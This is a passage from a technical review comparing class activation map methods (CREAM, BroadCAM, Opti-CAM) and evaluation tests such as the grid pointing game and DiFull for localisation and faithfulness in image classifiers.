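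In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) object to the equal tuning because people who have only class labels can't tune a method on annotated boxes. Localisation fell significantly when they chose the model from class labels alone and the threshold from the picture itself. Automatically generated boxes gave results comparable to manual ones. The percentages in the re-test are therefore probably too high for someone without annotations. CAM's ranking may well hold, because CAM was among the methods least sensitive to their settings.

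### CREAM

CREAM beats CAM on the re-test's measures. Xu and colleagues designed it to raise the values on the less distinctive parts of the object, which CAM fails to separate from the background.

During training, the method keeps two running averages of the features for each class, one for the foreground and one for the background. It treats a cell as foreground if its CAM value is at least 20% of the maximum. For a new picture, let F be the list of a cell's activations, with one number per channel, and let V₁ and V₂ be the foreground and background averages. The method then computes

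probability of foreground = a₁ exp(V₁·F / σ) / [a₁ exp(V₁·F / σ) + a₂ exp(V₂·F / σ)]

where a₁ and a₂ are the estimated shares of foreground and background in the picture and σ is a constant. It recalculates the averages and shares from this picture, weighting each cell by its probability, and repeats the step. After two rounds it adds the probabilities to the CAM heatmap.

A dog's body has the same fur as its head, so it resembles the foreground average more than a lawn does. The body can therefore get a probability near 1 even if it contributed little to the score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that CAM shows which pixels contribute to the prediction, while their method measures whether a pixel is more similar to the foreground or the background.

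Averaged over the three networks, localisation rose from 61.1% with CAM to 69.7% with CREAM for birds, from 62.4% to 67.5% for ImageNet and from 60.0% to 63.8% for OpenImages. These measures don't depend on a fixed threshold. On the older measure, which does, CREAM scored 86.7% for birds on VGG-16 and CAM scored 56.0%, a lead of 30.7 points. On the newer measure, the lead for the same network was 7.8 points. The two measures also treat IoU differently, but the choice of threshold probably accounts for much of the difference between the two leads.

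The probabilities alone, without the CAM map, reached 85.8% on the older measure, so nearly all the gain for birds comes from the part of the heatmap that doesn't divide up the class score. The number of rounds also matters, as one round gave 69.3% and four gave 75.3%. Finding the best number requires annotated boxes, a hidden form of help that the re-test was meant to equalise.

Xu and colleagues test only localisation. Deleting the newly brightened regions would show how much they affect the classifier's score. If removing the bird's body hardly lowers the score, CREAM is locating the bird by highlighting a region that wasn't necessary for the classification.

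### BroadCAM

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) distrusted the classifier for a different reason, which is that a network trained on few pictures can have unreliable final weights even when its feature maps are still useful. Their method, *BroadCAM*, therefore keeps the feature maps and gets the channel weights from a second classifier.

The first network trains as usual. The method then averages each feature map from its last two layers, which gives one list of numbers per training picture, and fits a ridge regression that predicts the labels from these lists. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

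squared prediction errors + λ × sum of squared weights

where λ controls how strongly it penalises large weights. The procedure also adds linear combinations of the averages as extra inputs, but the result still reduces to one weight per channel for each class. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, followed by a ReLU.

Lin and colleagues call the method "outcome-agnostic" because its weights don't come from the first network's scores or gradients. The method is still class-specific, since the regression fits separate weights for each class.

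The networks were trained on different shares of the available pictures. The table shows how well the heatmaps matched the annotated outlines, in percent, for PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs (with ResNeSt-269), OpenImages and microscope images of breast cancer. The measure differs between collections.

| Pictures | Share used for training | CAM | BroadCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 1% | 29.95 | 49.87 |
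| VOC | 100% | 58.45 | 57.49 |
| OpenImages | 1% | 38.47 | 52.71 |
| OpenImages | 100% | 65.05 | 68.10 |
| Breast cancer | 1% | 55.91 | 66.63 |
| Breast cancer | 100% | 74.14 | 74.93 |

The gain is large with 1% of the images and small or absent with all of them. Using two layers accounts for little of the gain. On VOC with 1% of the images and a smaller network, the last layer alone scored 46.21% and both layers together scored 46.40%. Part of the lead on OpenImages with all the images may come from the ReLU, because Grad-CAM, which also uses one, scored 67.12% there.

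Strictly speaking, the heatmap explains the regression rather than the network that the user trained. If the method uses one layer, the mean of the map before the ReLU equals the regression's score minus a constant, just as the mean of a CAM map equals the original classifier's score minus its bias. The original classifier may have produced its output with quite different weights.

In Lin and colleagues' examples with 1% of the training pictures, CAM gave negative weights to several channels that overlapped the object well, while BroadCAM gave them positive weights. Lin and colleagues regard the negative weights as noise, but if a channel really lowers the network's score for the class, a faithful heatmap should show that.

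Suppose a badly trained network gives the dog-face channel a weight of −0.5 for "dog" in the original four-cell picture, with the other weights unchanged. Its true dog map is then −2 on the dog and 0 on the cat. If the regression gives the sensible weights of 1, −0.5 and 0.5, BroadCAM's heatmap is 10 on the dog. This heatmap locates the dog but doesn't show why the network fails to recognise it.

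A user could compare the two classifiers' predictions on new pictures. If the predictions often differ, the heatmap explains the first classifier poorly. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the heatmap explains it well, because two classifiers with different weights can produce the same scores when channels overlap.

### Opti-CAM

Opti-CAM (2023) optimises the channel weights separately for each picture to find the mask that gives the highest class score. The paper that introduced it concludes from its experiments that localisation and the interpretation of a classifier are not necessarily aligned.

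The method's objective may explain this. It rewards a heatmap for keeping visible everything that raises the score, whether or not it belongs to the object. If water raises the score for "duck", the best mask includes the water, and the overlap with the duck gets worse.

A high score under the mask doesn't guarantee that the heatmap's proportions are correct. In the picture with only a dog, using the fur map alone as the mask leaves the head and body fully visible, preserving the full score of 3. Any weight on the dog-face map would dim the body after normalisation and lower the score. The highest-scoring heatmap therefore makes the head and body equally bright, although the head contributes five times as much. It covers the dog perfectly and correctly shows which parts to keep, but not how much each part added to the score.

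### The grid test

Since a network may use the background, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele replaced annotated boxes in 2021 with a grid of pictures from different classes, a test often called the grid pointing game. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used 2×2 grids built from ImageNet pictures that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. The score is the share of the heatmap's positive values that falls in the target's quarter:

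Lᵢ = hᵢ / (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)

where hᵢ is the sum of the positive values in quarter i.

For a class-agnostic heatmap the average result is known in advance. The map is the same for all four targets, so the four scores are simply the four shares of one map, and

(L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄) / 4 = 1/4

An averaged activation map therefore scores exactly 25% if each class in the grid is the target once, even if it outlines all four objects perfectly. The same holds for Eigen-CAM, because the test ignores negative values, and for any other class-agnostic map that isn't blank. On an n×n grid the figure is 1/n². If a researcher tests only one quarter, an averaged map can score higher or lower on a particular grid, but the expected score is still 25% if the pictures are placed randomly.

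The original four-cell picture has only two animals. The dog's share is 60% and the cat's is 40%, so the mean is 50%. Each class map scores 100% after the ReLU.

Class-specific methods varied widely in tests by Rao and colleagues. At the last layer, Grad-CAM located the correct quarter of the image well. Gradient methods applied to the pixels put positive values outside the target's quarter nearly as often as inside it, which implies a score not far above 25%. A score near 25% does not prove that a method ignores the class, since noise can also produce one.

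*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the comparison to seven networks. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM did poorly except near the last layer. Some gradient methods matched Grad-CAM when they were also applied to the last layer, so much of Grad-CAM's advantage in such comparisons comes from the layer it explains.

A heatmap's coarseness also affects its score. On the VGG networks, heavy blurring raised the score of integrated gradients above that of Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients averages pixel gradients over darker and lighter copies of the picture. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found a related effect in the ordinary pointing game. A common scoring program counts a hit if any pixel tied for the maximum lies on the object, which favours methods that give a whole patch one value. Picking a single tied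 pixel at random removed most of these methods' advantage. When values were averaged over cells of 16×16 pixels, Grad-CAM and LayerCAM were among the top scorers on ResNet-50.

A faithful heatmap doesn't always get a perfect grid score. Suppose the network in the dog and cat example had no cat-face filter. The cat's fur would raise the network's score for "dog", so the exact dog map would be 10 on the dog and 2 on the cat, giving a grid score of 83%. Rao and colleagues found the same problem in a grid with two breeds of dog. Covering one dog changed the score for the other breed, so a faithful heatmap had to mark both.

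DiFull disconnects the quarters. Each picture passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier, so no other quarter can influence its score. The top-left and bottom-right pictures belong to the same class, but for the top-left classifier, any nonzero heatmap value outside the top-left quarter is an error.

Grad-CAM has only one weight per channel, so it marked both pictures of the repeated class, just as it marked the unusable strip in the experiment of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. If the second picture were an exact copy of the first, the two quarters would get identical heatmaps and the score could not exceed 50%. The other methods with one weight per channel had the same fault, but LayerCAM did not. Multiplying gradients by activations cell by cell, as HiResCAM does, gave almost perfect results, apart from some spreading when the software enlarged the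 grid.

DiFull tests both localisation and faithfulness, because the researcher knows which regions the network could not have used. It can't check the heatmap inside the correct quarter, where a heatmap covering only the dog's head and one covering the whole dog would both score 100%.
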